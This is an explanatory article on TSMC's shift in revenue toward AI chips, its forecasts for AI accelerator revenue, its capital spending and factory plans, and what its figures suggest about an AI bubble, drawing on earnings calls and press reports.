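# TSMC's AI demand forecasts, capital spending and revenue shift toward AI

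## What TSMC sells and how its revenue moved from phones to AI

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a contract chipmaker based in Hsinchu, Taiwan. It manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, all of which other companies design. Every quarter it tells investors how much it sold, how much it expects to sell next and what it plans to spend on factories. Many analysts treat those figures as a gauge of overall demand for AI, although TSMC also makes chips for phones, laptops, cars and games consoles. Amounts below are in US dollars unless marked NT$ (New Taiwan dollars).

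### The foundry business

A foundry manufactures chips to other companies' designs. TSMC, founded in 1987, pioneered the "pure-play" foundry. According to its annual report for 2025, it sells no chips under its own name and so never competes with its customers. That policy helped an industry of "fabless" companies grow. These companies, which include Nvidia and AMD, design and sell chips but own no factories. Apple sells phones and computers rather than chips, but it also designs its own processors and has TSMC make them. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers, and companies headquartered in North America accounted for 75% of its revenue.

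TSMC mainly sells processed wafers, discs of silicon that each carry many copies of a customer's chip. It sorts its manufacturing technology into generations, from the older N7 and N5 through N3 to the new N2, with A14 to follow in 2028. Chips at 7 nanometres and below brought in 79% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings* (2026), a summary of the October earnings call. N2, which entered volume production in late 2025, already made up 8%.

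AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models in data centres, are typically sold twice. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip and orders it from TSMC, which makes the processor and usually also joins it to memory chips in a single unit. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version is CoWoS. Nvidia then sells the finished product, often to a cloud provider such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. TSMC's executives call these cloud companies their "customers' customers" and talk to them directly about future demand.

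TSMC manufactures most of the competing AI chip designs. On the July 2026 earnings call (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), chairman and CEO C.C. Wei said the makers of competing types of central processor for AI data centres were "almost all" TSMC customers. Asked about graphics processors and other accelerators as well, Wei said all of them were at TSMC. In October, Wei said the same of AI companies in general. TSMC's total business therefore may not change much when one chip designer takes business from another, which is a large part of its appeal as an indicator of AI demand.

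These statements come from the seller, but market data are consistent with them. Focus Taiwan reported that TrendForce, a research firm, put TSMC's share of the world foundry market at 69.9% in 2025, while Samsung Electronics was second with 7.2%. Neither this figure nor TSMC's own separates AI chips from other chips, and TSMC's is much lower, at 40%, because the company measures itself against a wider industry that includes packaging, testing and companies such as Intel that make chips they design themselves.

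TSMC's customers cannot easily switch to another foundry. A designer has to learn the new foundry's process, make test chips on it and then wait for the foundry to build up capacity, which Wei said takes about five years in all. Customers are less tied to TSMC for packaging, and those that package their chips elsewhere can still buy its wafers. In July, Wei conceded that TSMC's packaging capacity was tight enough to limit its customers' growth, and he welcomed Intel's competing technology, EMIB-T, as a relief.

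### The quarterly earnings call

TSMC holds its earnings calls in January, April, July and October. Chief financial officer Wendell Huang first reviews the past quarter and gives guidance for the next one, with ranges for revenue and profit margins at an assumed exchange rate. Huang and Wei then read prepared remarks on spending, demand, new factories and technology. Analysts from banks and research firms ask questions next, and Jeff Su, the head of investor relations, restates each one before an executive answers. TSMC publishes a transcript and labels the passages it adds or corrects afterwards.

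Most of the numbers are in the prepared remarks, and Wei often declines to give one when he answers questions. When a Deutsche Bank analyst asked in July whether demand for the newest chips exceeded supply by more than 30% to 50%, Wei said only that the gap was "very big".

TSMC's quarterly revenue guidance has tended to be low. For the fourth quarter of 2025, it forecast at most $33.4 billion and took in $33.7 billion. For the first quarter of 2026, the top of its range was $35.8 billion, and revenue was $35.9 billion, according to AlphaSense's summary of the earnings call. Second-quarter revenue was at the high end of the guided range. For the third quarter, TSMC forecast between $44.6 billion and $45.8 billion, and revenue was $46.72 billion (Nordqvist, 2026, *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*).

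Wei raised his forecast for 2026 revenue growth in dollars from close to 30% in January to slightly more than 40% in July and about 44% in October. The October guidance for fourth-quarter revenue was $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion, and its midpoint was about 6% above the market's estimate, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), an account of the call on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. If TSMC hits that midpoint, its revenue for 2026 will be about $176 billion.

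TSMC's third-quarter revenue rose 41.2% from a year earlier in US dollars but 50.9% in Taiwan dollars, because the Taiwan dollar had weakened over that period. TSMC gives its revenue guidance in US dollars, and comparisons over time are safer in that currency.

### Platforms and their shares of revenue

TSMC divides its revenue by the type of product its chips go into, and calls each type a platform. The two largest are high-performance computing (HPC) and smartphones. Three smaller platforms together brought in 9% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026: the Internet of Things (connected devices such as smartwatches and home appliances), automotive, and digital consumer electronics (mainly televisions and set-top boxes). About 2% more goes under "others".

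HPC is a broad category. In its annual report, TSMC lists PCs, tablets, games consoles, servers and mobile-network base stations as HPC products. HPC chips include AI accelerators, but also PC processors, consumer graphics chips, server processors and networking chips.

HPC already made up 51% of TSMC's revenue in 2024, while smartphones, the other main platform, made up 35%, Manufacturing Dive reported. The gap has since widened a great deal.

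| Period | HPC | Smartphones | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 51% | 35% | about $90 billion |
| 2025 | 58% | 29% | $122 billion |
| Third quarter 2025 | 57% | 30% | $33.1 billion |
| Fourth quarter 2025 | 55% | 32% | $33.7 billion |
| Second quarter 2026 | 66% | 22% | $40.2 billion |
| Third quarter 2026 | 68% | 21% | $46.7 billion |

The full-year and fourth-quarter 2025 figures come from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Phone makers order heavily in the second half of the year, and the smartphone share rose at the end of 2025 before dropping in 2026. Most of the shift in the table came in the nine months after the end of 2025, when HPC's share rose 13 percentage points.

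The phone share of revenue can fall because phone revenue shrank or only because HPC revenue grew faster. Converting the percentages into dollars shows which happened. TSMC's *Q3 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2025) gives the shares for the third quarter of 2025, and comparing them with the same quarter of 2026 avoids distortion from seasonal swings in phone sales.

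| Platform | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPC | $18.9 billion | $31.8 billion | +$12.9 billion |
| Smartphones | $9.9 billion | $9.8 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Everything else | $4.3 billion | $5.1 billion | +$0.8 billion |
| Total | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion | +$13.6 billion |

Phone revenue was roughly flat. The small decline in the table is within rounding error, because TSMC rounds its shares to whole percentages, which could hide a change of several hundred million dollars in either direction. HPC revenue grew by 68% and accounted for about 95% of the company's growth. HPC added slightly more revenue in a single year than the $12.4 billion to $12.7 billion that TSMC (2020) forecast for the entire company for the fourth quarter of 2020 in that October's results release.

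Flat phone revenue may reflect limited factory capacity as well as weak demand. TSMC expected smartphone sales to fall in 2026 because memory chips had become scarce and expensive, and Wei said on both the July and October calls that rising component prices were hurting consumer products. But TSMC makes phone processors in the same advanced factories as AI chips, and those factories cannot fill all their orders. The platform figures do not separate the effect of weak demand from that of limited capacity.

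### AI accelerators within HPC

HPC's 68% share of revenue includes chips other than AI accelerators, so it can greatly overstate how much of TSMC's business depends on AI. In 2025, HPC brought in $71 billion, or 58% of revenue. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of 2025 revenue. If that means 17% to 19%, accelerators brought in roughly $21 billion to $23 billion, less than a third of HPC revenue, and other chips brought in the remaining nearly $50 billion.

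Some of those other chips go into AI data centres too. An AI server needs central processors and networking chips beside its accelerators, and Wei has named both as growing sources of AI demand in 2026. The share of revenue that depends on AI therefore lies somewhere between the accelerator figure and the HPC figure. TSMC's quarterly platform breakdown has no line for accelerators that would narrow the range. (The next section sets out what the company counts as an accelerator and how fast it expects that revenue to grow.)

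HPC revenue is a better guide to the growth of AI revenue than to its size. TSMC expected PC sales to decline in 2026 and server shipments to grow by a low-teens percentage, and it described consumer markets as weak all year. If HPC revenue from PCs and consoles was flat or falling, most of the $12.9 billion increase in HPC revenue between the two third quarters must have come from data centres, and AI is the obvious reason. This is an inference, because TSMC does not report the figure.

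### Customer concentration

The same shift has changed who TSMC's biggest customers are. Its ten largest customers accounted for 68% of revenue in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 76% in 2024, according to its 2024 annual report. The largest alone accounted for 23%, 25% and 22%. TSMC does not name these customers, but TechSoda, a newsletter on the chip industry, identifies the largest in those years as Apple and the second-largest, at 12% in 2024, as Nvidia.

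Nvidia appears to have overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2025. The largest customer bought NT$726.9 billion (about $23 billion) worth of chips, and its share of revenue rose from 12% to 19%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Nvidia Surpasses Apple to Become TSMC's Largest Customer Amid AI Boom*. TSMC's accounts call this buyer only "client A". It is thought to be Nvidia because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had become TSMC's top customer, according to a Taiwan News article that user nl (2026) reposted on the SemiWiki forum. "Client B", presumably Apple, spent about NT$645 billion, or 17% of TSMC's revenue.

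By these figures, the top two customers together made up about 36% of revenue in 2025, the same as in 2023, while the largest customer's share fell from 25% to 19%. The larger change is in what drives the largest customer's orders. Apple's orders depend on consumers buying phones and computers, while Nvidia's depend on the construction of AI data centres.

The "high-teens" figure for accelerators seems to cover a rather narrow category. It is no larger than Nvidia's 19%, even though AMD and the designers of custom AI chips also order accelerators from TSMC. Some of what Nvidia buys, such as graphics chips for gaming, presumably falls outside the category.

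On the July 2026 call, Jim Fontanelli of Arete Research asked how TSMC saw the risk of customer concentration. He said AI demand was outgrowing every other market and TSMC's exposure to its top five customers was becoming "meaningfully larger than at any point in your history". "No, that's not our concern," Wei answered. He said TSMC was happy to see its customers grow, some of them very fast, and that it was wrong to think only the big ones were getting bigger, because the AI industry had "a lot of new players".

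TSMC is more cautious in its annual report for 2024. In a passage on the risks of sales concentration, quoted by TechSoda, the company warns that a more concentrated customer base exposes its revenue to swings in demand from large customers. Wei's answer is also incomplete, because new chip designers make TSMC less dependent on Nvidia but not less dependent on AI. He says the demand comes mainly from cloud service providers, which are the customers of TSMC's customers. If those few companies cut their spending together, orders from old and new designers would fall at the same time.

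## The forecast for AI chip revenue

In January 2025 and again in January 2026, TSMC forecast the compound annual growth rate (CAGR) of its AI accelerator revenue to 2029. A CAGR is the constant yearly rate that would take a starting value to an end value. The 2026 forecast is a CAGR in the mid-to-high 50s percent.

### What counts as an AI accelerator

The current definition dates from the January 2025 earnings call. According to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Wei said the category covers "AI GPU, AI ASICs, and HBM controllers" that train or run AI models in data centres. GPUs are graphics processors that Nvidia and AMD sell to many buyers. ASICs are custom chips, which a large cloud company may order for its own use. HBM, or high-bandwidth memory, is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor, and the controller is the logic chip at its base.

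HBM controllers were new to the definition. Wei said high volumes were still six months to a year away, so the controllers can have added little to revenue in 2024, the base year, and will add to growth after it.

TSMC excludes server CPUs, or central processors, from the category. These chips have become more important with AI agents, which carry out tasks by operating other software. On the April 2026 call (*Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), Charles Shi of Needham asked for AI figures that included CPUs. Wei replied that TSMC still left them out because it could not distinguish conventional server CPUs from AI server CPUs. He added that it "might consider" including them later.

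The subject came up again in July, when Charlie Chan of Morgan Stanley asked for a new growth rate and mentioned demand for CPUs. Su, restating the question, asked what the definition was and whether it included CPUs. Wei addressed only the growth rate. But according to TSMC's transcript, his prepared remarks that day had described CPUs as a source of demand "in addition to AI accelerators", which suggests that the definition had not changed.

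The definition also excludes networking chips, which carry data between the processors in an AI data centre. Wei said in January 2026 that TSMC calls such products non-AI "but actually they're related to AI". The definition covers only data centres, so phone processors with AI functions count as smartphone revenue, as do any extra sales if AI features make phone chips larger or lead people to replace their phones sooner. Wei expected both effects in January 2025. Some older types of chip also depend on AI demand. In July 2026 Wei said power-management chips were in short supply because AI data centres need so many.

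The definition lists types of chip but does not specify whether TSMC's revenue from packaging them counts. Advanced packaging accounted for about 8% of revenue in 2024 and slightly over 10% in 2025, and in January 2025 Wei described demand for CoWoS as "all AI-focused". Whether packaging is included could therefore change the accelerator share by several percentage points.

Chips outside TSMC's definition of AI accelerators accounted for more than half of HPC's revenue growth in 2025. HPC revenue rose by about $25 billion that year, and accelerators contributed an estimated $7 billion to $12 billion of the increase, based on TSMC's rounded revenue shares.

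### How the forecast has changed

TSMC's first forecasts used a different category, "server AI processors", which included CPUs if they performed AI training or inference. On the July 2023 call, the company said these chips made up about 6% of revenue and would grow at close to 50% a year for five years, reaching a low-teens percentage of revenue. In April 2024 it kept the 50% growth rate but expected a share above 20% by 2028. The original forecast for the share proved far too low, because accelerators, a narrower category that excludes CPUs, already made up "close to mid-teens percent" of revenue in 2024.

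| Earnings call | Forecast growth in AI revenue | Period |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Close to 50% a year | Next five years |
| April 2024 | 50% a year | Next five years |
| January 2025 | Approaching mid-40s percent a year | 2024–2029 |
| October 2025 | A little better than the mid-40s | 2024–2029 |
| January 2026 | Approaching mid-to-high 50s percent a year | 2024–2029 |
| April 2026 | "Toward higher 50s" | 2024–2029 |
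| July 2026 | "Stronger than what we said before", no number | 2024–2029 |

In January 2025, TSMC's forecast used a new definition and a later starting point, 2024, a year in which accelerator revenue more than tripled. The drop from 50% to the mid-40s was therefore not a downgrade. The later revisions all use the same start and end years, so they can be compared directly.

In July 2026 Wei said he was not giving a growth rate because it "continues to increase". Laura Chen asked for the rate again in October, according to 张. EconoTimes' *TSMC Projects 58% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth as Expansion Weighs on Margins* (2026) reported that Wei said the earlier estimate for growth through 2029 may be conservative. This adds little, because he had already said in July that growth would be stronger than forecast. Without a new figure, the January 2026 range remains the best basis for calculations.

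Despite these upward revisions, TSMC probably missed its January 2025 forecast that accelerator revenue would double that year, or met it only narrowly. If "close to mid-teens" means 13% to 15% of 2024 revenue and "high-teens" means 17% to 19% of 2025 revenue, accelerator revenue grew by between 54% and 99%. Total revenue grew by 35.9%, well above the forecast of close to mid-20s percent, so most of the unexpected growth seems to have come from other chips.

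### What the forecast implies for 2029

In January 2025, TSMC forecast that its total revenue would grow by nearly 20% a year in US dollars over the same five years. It raised that forecast to 25% in January 2026.

TSMC's revenue in 2024 was $90 billion. If AI accelerators made up 15% of that, they brought in $13.5 billion. Five years of growth at 45% a year would multiply that by 6.4, and five years at 57% would multiply it by 9.5.

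| | January 2025 forecast | January 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerator growth per year | 45% | 57% |
| Total revenue growth per year | 20% | 25% |
| AI accelerator revenue in 2029 | $87 billion | $129 billion |
| Total revenue in 2029 | $224 billion | $275 billion |
| AI accelerator share in 2029 | 39% | 47% |
| Implied growth of all other revenue | 12% a year | 14% a year |

The higher AI forecast accounts for $42 billion of the $51 billion that the revision added to total revenue in 2029. TSMC's outlook for the rest of its business barely changed. If TSMC had raised only the company-wide growth rate to 25% and left AI growth at 45%, accelerators would make up about 31% of revenue in 2029 instead of 47%.

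These results are sensitive to the starting share. If it were 13% instead of 15%, accelerator revenue in 2029 would be $112 billion and its share about 41%. TSMC also says that growth will "approach" these rates, so the table slightly overstates the forecast. A CAGR describes average growth over the whole period, so AI revenue could fall in 2027 and still reach $129 billion in 2029. In January 2025, Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether growth might slow for a time and then pick up again, and Wei said it was too early to comment.

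### How 2026 compares

The company-wide forecast already looks low. Wei raised his forecast for 2026 growth on every call after January, first to above 30% in April, and the total increase from close to 30% to about 44% is worth about $17 billion. Counting 2025, TSMC's January forecast for total revenue growth has been more than ten percentage points too low two years in a row. When Wei defended the 25% rate in January 2026, he told analysts that "we used to be conservative, you know that".

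TSMC would need to grow by only 16% a year to increase its revenue from about $176 billion in 2026 to $275 billion in 2029. Under the January forecast for 2026, it would have needed 20% a year. If it instead grew by 25% a year from 2026, its 2029 revenue would be $344 billion and its five-year growth rate would be 31% a year.

The midpoint of TSMC's fourth-quarter guidance is $53.3 billion, or $213 billion at an annual rate. TSMC therefore expects to end 2026 with sales running at more than three quarters of the level that the forecast implies for 2029. Either the company expects a sharp slowdown or the 25% figure is out of date. In July, Haas Liu of BofA asked for a sales outlook beyond 2026, and Wei said only that the next few years would be "very good business".

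The AI forecast is harder to check, because the 2026 guidance covers all of TSMC's products. If accelerator revenue rose by 57% in 2026, from roughly $22 billion the year before, it would add about $12.5 billion, less than a quarter of the $54 billion by which TSMC expects total revenue to grow. Accelerator revenue would have to more than double to supply even half of that increase. Since phone revenue is flat and other consumer markets are weak, probably either accelerators are growing much faster than the forecast rate, as Wei's remarks suggest, or CPUs, networking chips and other products outside the definition are growing very quickly. Both would be evidence of strong AI demand, but only faster accelerator growth would show that the accelerator forecast is too low.

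The rising guidance also reflects how much TSMC can produce. Asked in January 2025 whether AI revenue might exceed the forecast, Wei said he hoped so, and that he hoped his team could "provide enough capacity to support it". New factories take years to build, so within a year TSMC can increase output mainly by getting more wafers from its existing factories or by converting N5 equipment to make N3 chips. When orders exceed capacity, TSMC may raise its revenue forecast because its engineers have found ways to increase output, even if demand has not changed, or because the average wafer sells for more.

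### Dollars, wafers and computing power

TSMC's forecasts are for revenue in dollars. Revenue can rise because the company makes more wafers, because it raises prices, or because customers move to newer, more expensive processes.

On the January 2026 call, Brett Simpson of Arete Research estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen by around 20% in 2025, for the second year running, and asked whether that was the "new normal". Huang neither confirmed nor disputed the estimate. He said the average price would keep rising, as it had in the past, because each new process costs more than the last. He added that in recent years higher prices had been just enough to cover the rising cost of equipment, materials and labour.

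Shipment data support Simpson's estimate for 2024. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 12.9 million 12-inch wafers that year, up 7.5% from 12.0 million in 2023, according to its annual report. Revenue grew by 30%. Revenue per wafer therefore rose by about 21%, from roughly $5,800 to $7,000, and accounted for most of the company's growth. The measure is imperfect because revenue includes packaging and other services. Much of the rise came from customers shifting to more advanced processes, as those at 7 nanometres and below went from 58% of wafer revenue to 69%.

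If revenue per wafer kept rising by 20% a year, TSMC could meet its 25% growth forecast by producing only about 4% more wafers each year. Growing AI revenue by 57% a year would require about 31% more. The second figure is especially rough, because accelerators already use advanced processes and their average price per wafer may not rise in line with the company's. Still, AI revenue could grow ninefold by 2029 with a much smaller increase in the number of wafers.

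Computing power may grow faster than AI chip revenue. In January 2026 Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs pointed out that the use of tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process, was growing faster than TSMC's AI revenue. He asked what the company's forecast assumed about tokens. He also asked how many gigawatts of data-centre capacity the forecast chips would fill, since developers usually describe the size of AI data centres by their power consumption.

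Wei gave no conversion for either tokens or gigawatts. He said he too had tried to understand the growth in tokens, but that performance had almost doubled or tripled between successive generations of Nvidia's chips (Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin), and he had "lost the track". He was more interested in how much money TSMC could make from each gigawatt. When Lu asked in April whether the company used token growth in its planning, Wei again described strong signals from customers. Converting the AI forecast into chips, tokens or gigawatts therefore requires assumptions about price and performance that TSMC has not disclosed.

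## How much TSMC is spending on new factories, and when it pays off

TSMC needs enough factories to meet its revenue forecasts, and it has to pay for them years before they produce anything. Its capital expenditure (capex), the money it spends on buildings and equipment it will use for years, was $29.8 billion in 2024 and $40.9 billion in 2025. It has budgeted $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026.

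### The 2026 budget

In January, TSMC set its 2026 capital budget at $52–56 billion. In April it said it expected to spend close to the top of that range, and Wei said the company was bringing in equipment as fast as it could. TSMC raised the range to $60–64 billion in July and kept it there in October while raising its revenue forecast, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The midpoint, $62 billion, would be 52% more than TSMC spent in 2025.

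The table compares quarterly spending with revenue. Its last row shows what remains of the budget, next to TSMC's revenue guidance.

| Quarter of 2026 | Capex | Revenue | Capex as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $11.1 billion | $35.9 billion | 31% |
| Second | $15.7 billion | $40.2 billion | 39% |
| Third | $13.8 billion | $46.7 billion | 30% |
| Fourth (implied) | $19.4–23.4 billion | $52.3–54.3 billion | 36–44% |

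TSMC spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months, almost as much as in all of 2025. To reach the bottom of its range, it must spend 24% more in the fourth quarter than in the second, the quarter with its highest spending so far. If it matched the second quarter, it would spend $56.3 billion for the year, close to the top of the January range.

TSMC can spend less than it budgeted because equipment arrives late, even if demand has not weakened. Huang said in July that he foresaw no bottlenecks. In October, according to the translated transcript that 张 published, he said equipment supply was tight but that TSMC had prepared for this with its suppliers.

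TSMC generates more than enough cash to pay for its new factories. In the first three quarters of 2026, its operations generated about NT$2.4 trillion in cash, nearly twice the NT$1.3 trillion it spent on capital projects. At the end of September it held $126 billion in cash and securities, enough to cover two years of capital spending at the 2026 rate.

TSMC has published no budget for later years. It spent $101 billion from 2023 to 2025. In January, Bruce Lu of Goldman Sachs suggested $200 billion for the next three years, and Huang declined to give a number. In April, Huang said spending over those years would be "significantly higher" than in the previous three. Spending $62 billion a year from 2026 to 2028 would total $186 billion. If TSMC spends $62 billion in 2026, it would need to average $69 billion in 2027 and 2028 to reach Lu's figure, and analysts' average forecast for 2027 is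 already higher than that.

### What the money buys

TSMC plans to put 70% to 80% of the 2026 budget, or roughly $43 billion to $50 billion, into advanced processes. About 10% goes to specialty technologies, such as those for image sensors and car chips. The remaining 10% to 20% covers advanced packaging, testing, masks (the patterned plates used to print circuits onto wafers) and other items. TSMC gave the same split in January and July, so the increase did not visibly favour any one category.

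These shares do not show how much TSMC spends on packaging alone. In July Evelyn Yu of Goldman Sachs suggested that the company report that figure separately. Wei replied that TSMC moves money wherever it finds a bottleneck, and that chip-testing machines had also become scarce.

A 52% increase in spending also buys less than 52% more capacity, because tool prices have risen. When Felix Pan of KGI Securities asked in July why the budget had grown, Wei gave rising demand as the main reason and inflation as the second: "Now we buy the tools with inflation price." He did not say how much each contributed.

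Capacity for newer processes also costs more to build, even without inflation. In January Huang said the equipment and buildings needed to make 1,000 N2 wafers a month cost "substantially" more than for the same number of N3 wafers, and that A14 would cost more still. TSMC doesn't publish the difference. If capacity cost 20% more per wafer than in 2025, for example, 52% more spending would buy only 27% more capacity.

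TSMC's capacity plans are better evidence of physical growth. Yu cited a company chart showing N2 capacity growing by about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei said the figure was now "bigger". In October he said N2 capacity would more than double in 2027. These percentages are high partly because N2 production began only in late 2025, but growth this large means TSMC is buying much more capacity as well as paying higher prices.

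### The delay between spending and output

TSMC starts planning capacity with its customers at least two to three years before they need it. It then has to secure land and permits, put up the building and its clean rooms, and install the equipment. Wei says a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production.

TSMC had finished building its second Arizona factory by January 2026 and planned to install equipment there that year. It now expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned but about a year and a half after it finished the building.

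In January, Brett Simpson of Arete Research asked whether the 2026 budget would bring supply and demand closer to balance in 2027. Wei said the spending would contribute "almost none" in 2026 and "a little bit" in 2027. TSMC was looking to increase capacity significantly in 2028 and 2029, and he hoped the gap would narrow then.

The dates for new N3 factories fit that answer. TSMC gave the first three in April and announced the second Tainan factory in October.

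| New N3 factory | Planned start of volume production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | First half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | First half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

TSMC does not normally add capacity to a process once capacity reaches its target, but Wei said it was doing so for N3 because of demand for AI. N3 has been in production since late 2022, so TSMC is betting that customers will still want large volumes of it when it is five or more years old and the last of these factories open.

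Until then, TSMC is raising productivity, converting N5 equipment and moving work between its N7, N5 and N3 lines. This seems to have shifted its sales toward N3, which rose from 25% to 33% of wafer revenue between the first and third quarters of 2026, while N5 fell from 36% to 28%. Allowing for growth in total revenue, N3 sales rose by about 70% and N5 sales were flat, before any of the four factories in the table had opened. Higher prices and equipment from earlier budgets may also have contributed to N3's growth.

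The cost of new factories also takes time to lower TSMC's profits. TSMC spreads the cost over several years as depreciation, which mostly begins when the equipment starts operating. In January, TSMC expected depreciation to rise by a high-teens percentage in 2026, far less than the rise in capex. Depreciation on this year's spending will come mainly in later years, whether or not TSMC has enough orders to fill the factories.

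### Capital intensity

Capital intensity is capex divided by revenue in the same period. It shows whether TSMC is investing more relative to its size or spending more only because it has grown.

| Period | Capex | Revenue | Capital intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2022 | $66 billion | $133 billion | 50% |
| 2023 | $30 billion | $69 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 34% |
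| 2026 (budget and guidance) | $60–64 billion | about $176 billion | 34–36% |

Since 2024, TSMC's capital spending has grown roughly in step with its revenue. The company is spending about twice as many dollars a year as in 2021–2022, but a much smaller share of its sales. Measured by share of sales, the current expansion is less aggressive than the previous one.

In April Sunny Lin of UBS asked whether that would last. Huang said revenue had grown faster than capex in the past few years and would continue to do so "if we do our job right". He expected no "sudden surge in capital intensity". Revenue did grow faster from 2023 to 2025, by 77% against 35% for capex. But in 2025 alone capex grew slightly faster than revenue, by 37% against 36%, and at the midpoint of the budget it will grow by 52% in 2026, against 44% for revenue.

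The ratio also compares spending on future factories with sales from existing ones. It will look low while revenue is rising quickly, even if TSMC is building too much. If revenue fell back to its 2025 level, a $62 billion budget would equal 51% of sales, about the same as in 2021–2022.

### What happened after the 2021 spending plan

TSMC last made a large public commitment of this kind in 2021, when the pandemic had raised demand for electronics and chips were scarce. It planned to spend $100 billion over three years and budgeted $40 billion to $44 billion for 2022 alone.

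Demand for phones and PCs then weakened. In October 2022 TSMC cut that year's budget to about $36 billion, which it said was about half because of its demand outlook and half because of late equipment deliveries. Its revenue fell about 9% in 2023, from $76 billion to $69 billion. Some production lines, particularly those for N7, were partly idle. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from about 60% to 54%.

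TSMC still came close to its original plan. The multi-year totals Huang gave in January 2026 imply that it spent about $96 billion from 2021 to 2023. It could trim its budget within months, but was still left with the factories it had already built or begun.

On each call in 2026, Huang said that higher capex is "always correlated" with higher growth opportunities in the following years. Revenue fell after the 2022 spending, so the link does not hold from one year to the next. It held up better over a longer period. Revenue grew by 30% in 2024 and 36% in 2025, and Simpson described TSMC as short of capacity for AI customers since 2024. The long-term growth the company expected came later than it had predicted, and much of it came from AI rather than from the phones and PCs that had driven demand in 2021.

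The slowdown probably contributed to the present shortage. Factories take two to three years to start production after they are funded, so those that could have eased the shortage in 2026 would have needed funding in 2023 and 2024, when TSMC was spending only about $30 billion a year. Analysts asked in April and July for another three-year figure like the one from 2021, and Huang declined both times.

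### Expansion plans without firm dates

TSMC's largest announced investment is in Arizona. In July it added $100 billion to its plans there, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would probably pay for four or more additional factories, including packaging plants. Asked for a timetable, he said the company had a plan but no "firm schedule", because the pace would depend on the market and customers.

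The $265 billion is 1.6 times TSMC's worldwide capital spending from 2021 to 2025. It includes money already spent, and future Arizona spending will be part of the company's annual budgets rather than add to them. The total has no end date, so it doesn't show how much TSMC will spend in any particular year.

TSMC's first Arizona factory has been in volume production since late 2024. By January 2026 the company had begun building the third and was applying for permits for a fourth and for its first packaging plant there. It has said that about 30% of its capacity for N2 and newer processes will be in Arizona once the site is complete. In January Gokul Hariharan of JPMorgan asked when it would reach that share, and Wei gave no date.

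Most of the new factories will be in Taiwan. TSMC plans 13 for advanced processes and packaging there over the next several years, and in October Wei said it would build another five or six abroad. He said nearly 20 factories were already under construction worldwide, according to 张's transcript.

A Texas site is at a much earlier stage. Wei said in October that TSMC had sent a team to assess it. ABC News' *Taiwan chipmaker TSMC explores Texas investment to expand production in the US* (2026) reports that the company is also open to working with Terafab, a chip manufacturing complex that Elon Musk plans in the state. Wei said talks were continuing and that TSMC would have to operate any factory involved. The US$265 billion figure in TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Texas Expansion That Could Top US$265B* (2026) comes from unnamed sources cited by the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News,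 and Wei has confirmed only the assessment.

### The cost of producing abroad

TSMC's factories outside Taiwan cost more to run, and they lower its gross margin while they build up production. In January the company expected them to reduce the margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years and 3 to 4 points later. By October it had lowered its estimate for 2026 to nearly 2 points because of its larger scale and cost savings. It still expected the reduction to grow to 3 to 4 points over the next several years as more US factories start production. On 2026 revenue of about $176 billion, 3 to 4 points would be $5 billion to $7 billion a year.

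N2 is also reducing the margin, by an expected 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of 2026, because a new process is less profitable while production is building up. This effect should fade as output grows. It has faded for N3, which TSMC expected to reach the company's average margin in the second half of 2026.

So far, full factories and lower production costs have more than offset both effects. Gross margin rose from 59.9% in 2025 to 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, then slipped to 66.4% in the third. TSMC's long-term target is 56% or higher through the ups and downs of the chip market. The current margin is about ten points above that minimum, so the company has room to absorb the cost of overseas production, but the margin depends on customers ordering enough chips to keep the factories full.

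## What TSMC's figures can say about an AI bubble

A bubble here means investment that later returns cannot justify. By this definition, data centres that cost more than they ever earn would be a bubble even if AI is useful and popular. Most of the money at risk belongs to the cloud providers and AI companies that use the chips, and to their lenders. TSMC is usually one step removed from these companies because it sells mainly to chip designers.

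### How analysts read the figures

Journalists and analysts often cite TSMC as evidence that AI demand is sound. TechNews' *AI 需求不是泡沫？* (2026) described the company's June shareholder meeting as direct confirmation that the AI boom was real. In August, DIGITIMES's *華碩伺服器展望上修、美超微訂單創高 NVIDIA財報再拚超標* (2026) countered fears of a bubble by citing Wei's knowledge of cloud providers' needs, their rising capital spending and record orders at the server maker Supermicro. The chairman of Pegatron and the chief operating officer of the packaging company ASE were also optimistic, according to 三立新聞網's *AI股大怒神2／AI泡沫化疑慮再起 電子業大咖：需求強強滾*, though their companies profit from the same boom.

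Analysts also treat forecasts of TSMC's capex as a signal. In October, 张, citing Bloomberg, reported that Goldman Sachs estimated $85 billion for 2027 and UBS $90 billion, against an average of $75 billion. These estimates are 37%, 45% and 21% above the midpoint of the 2026 budget.

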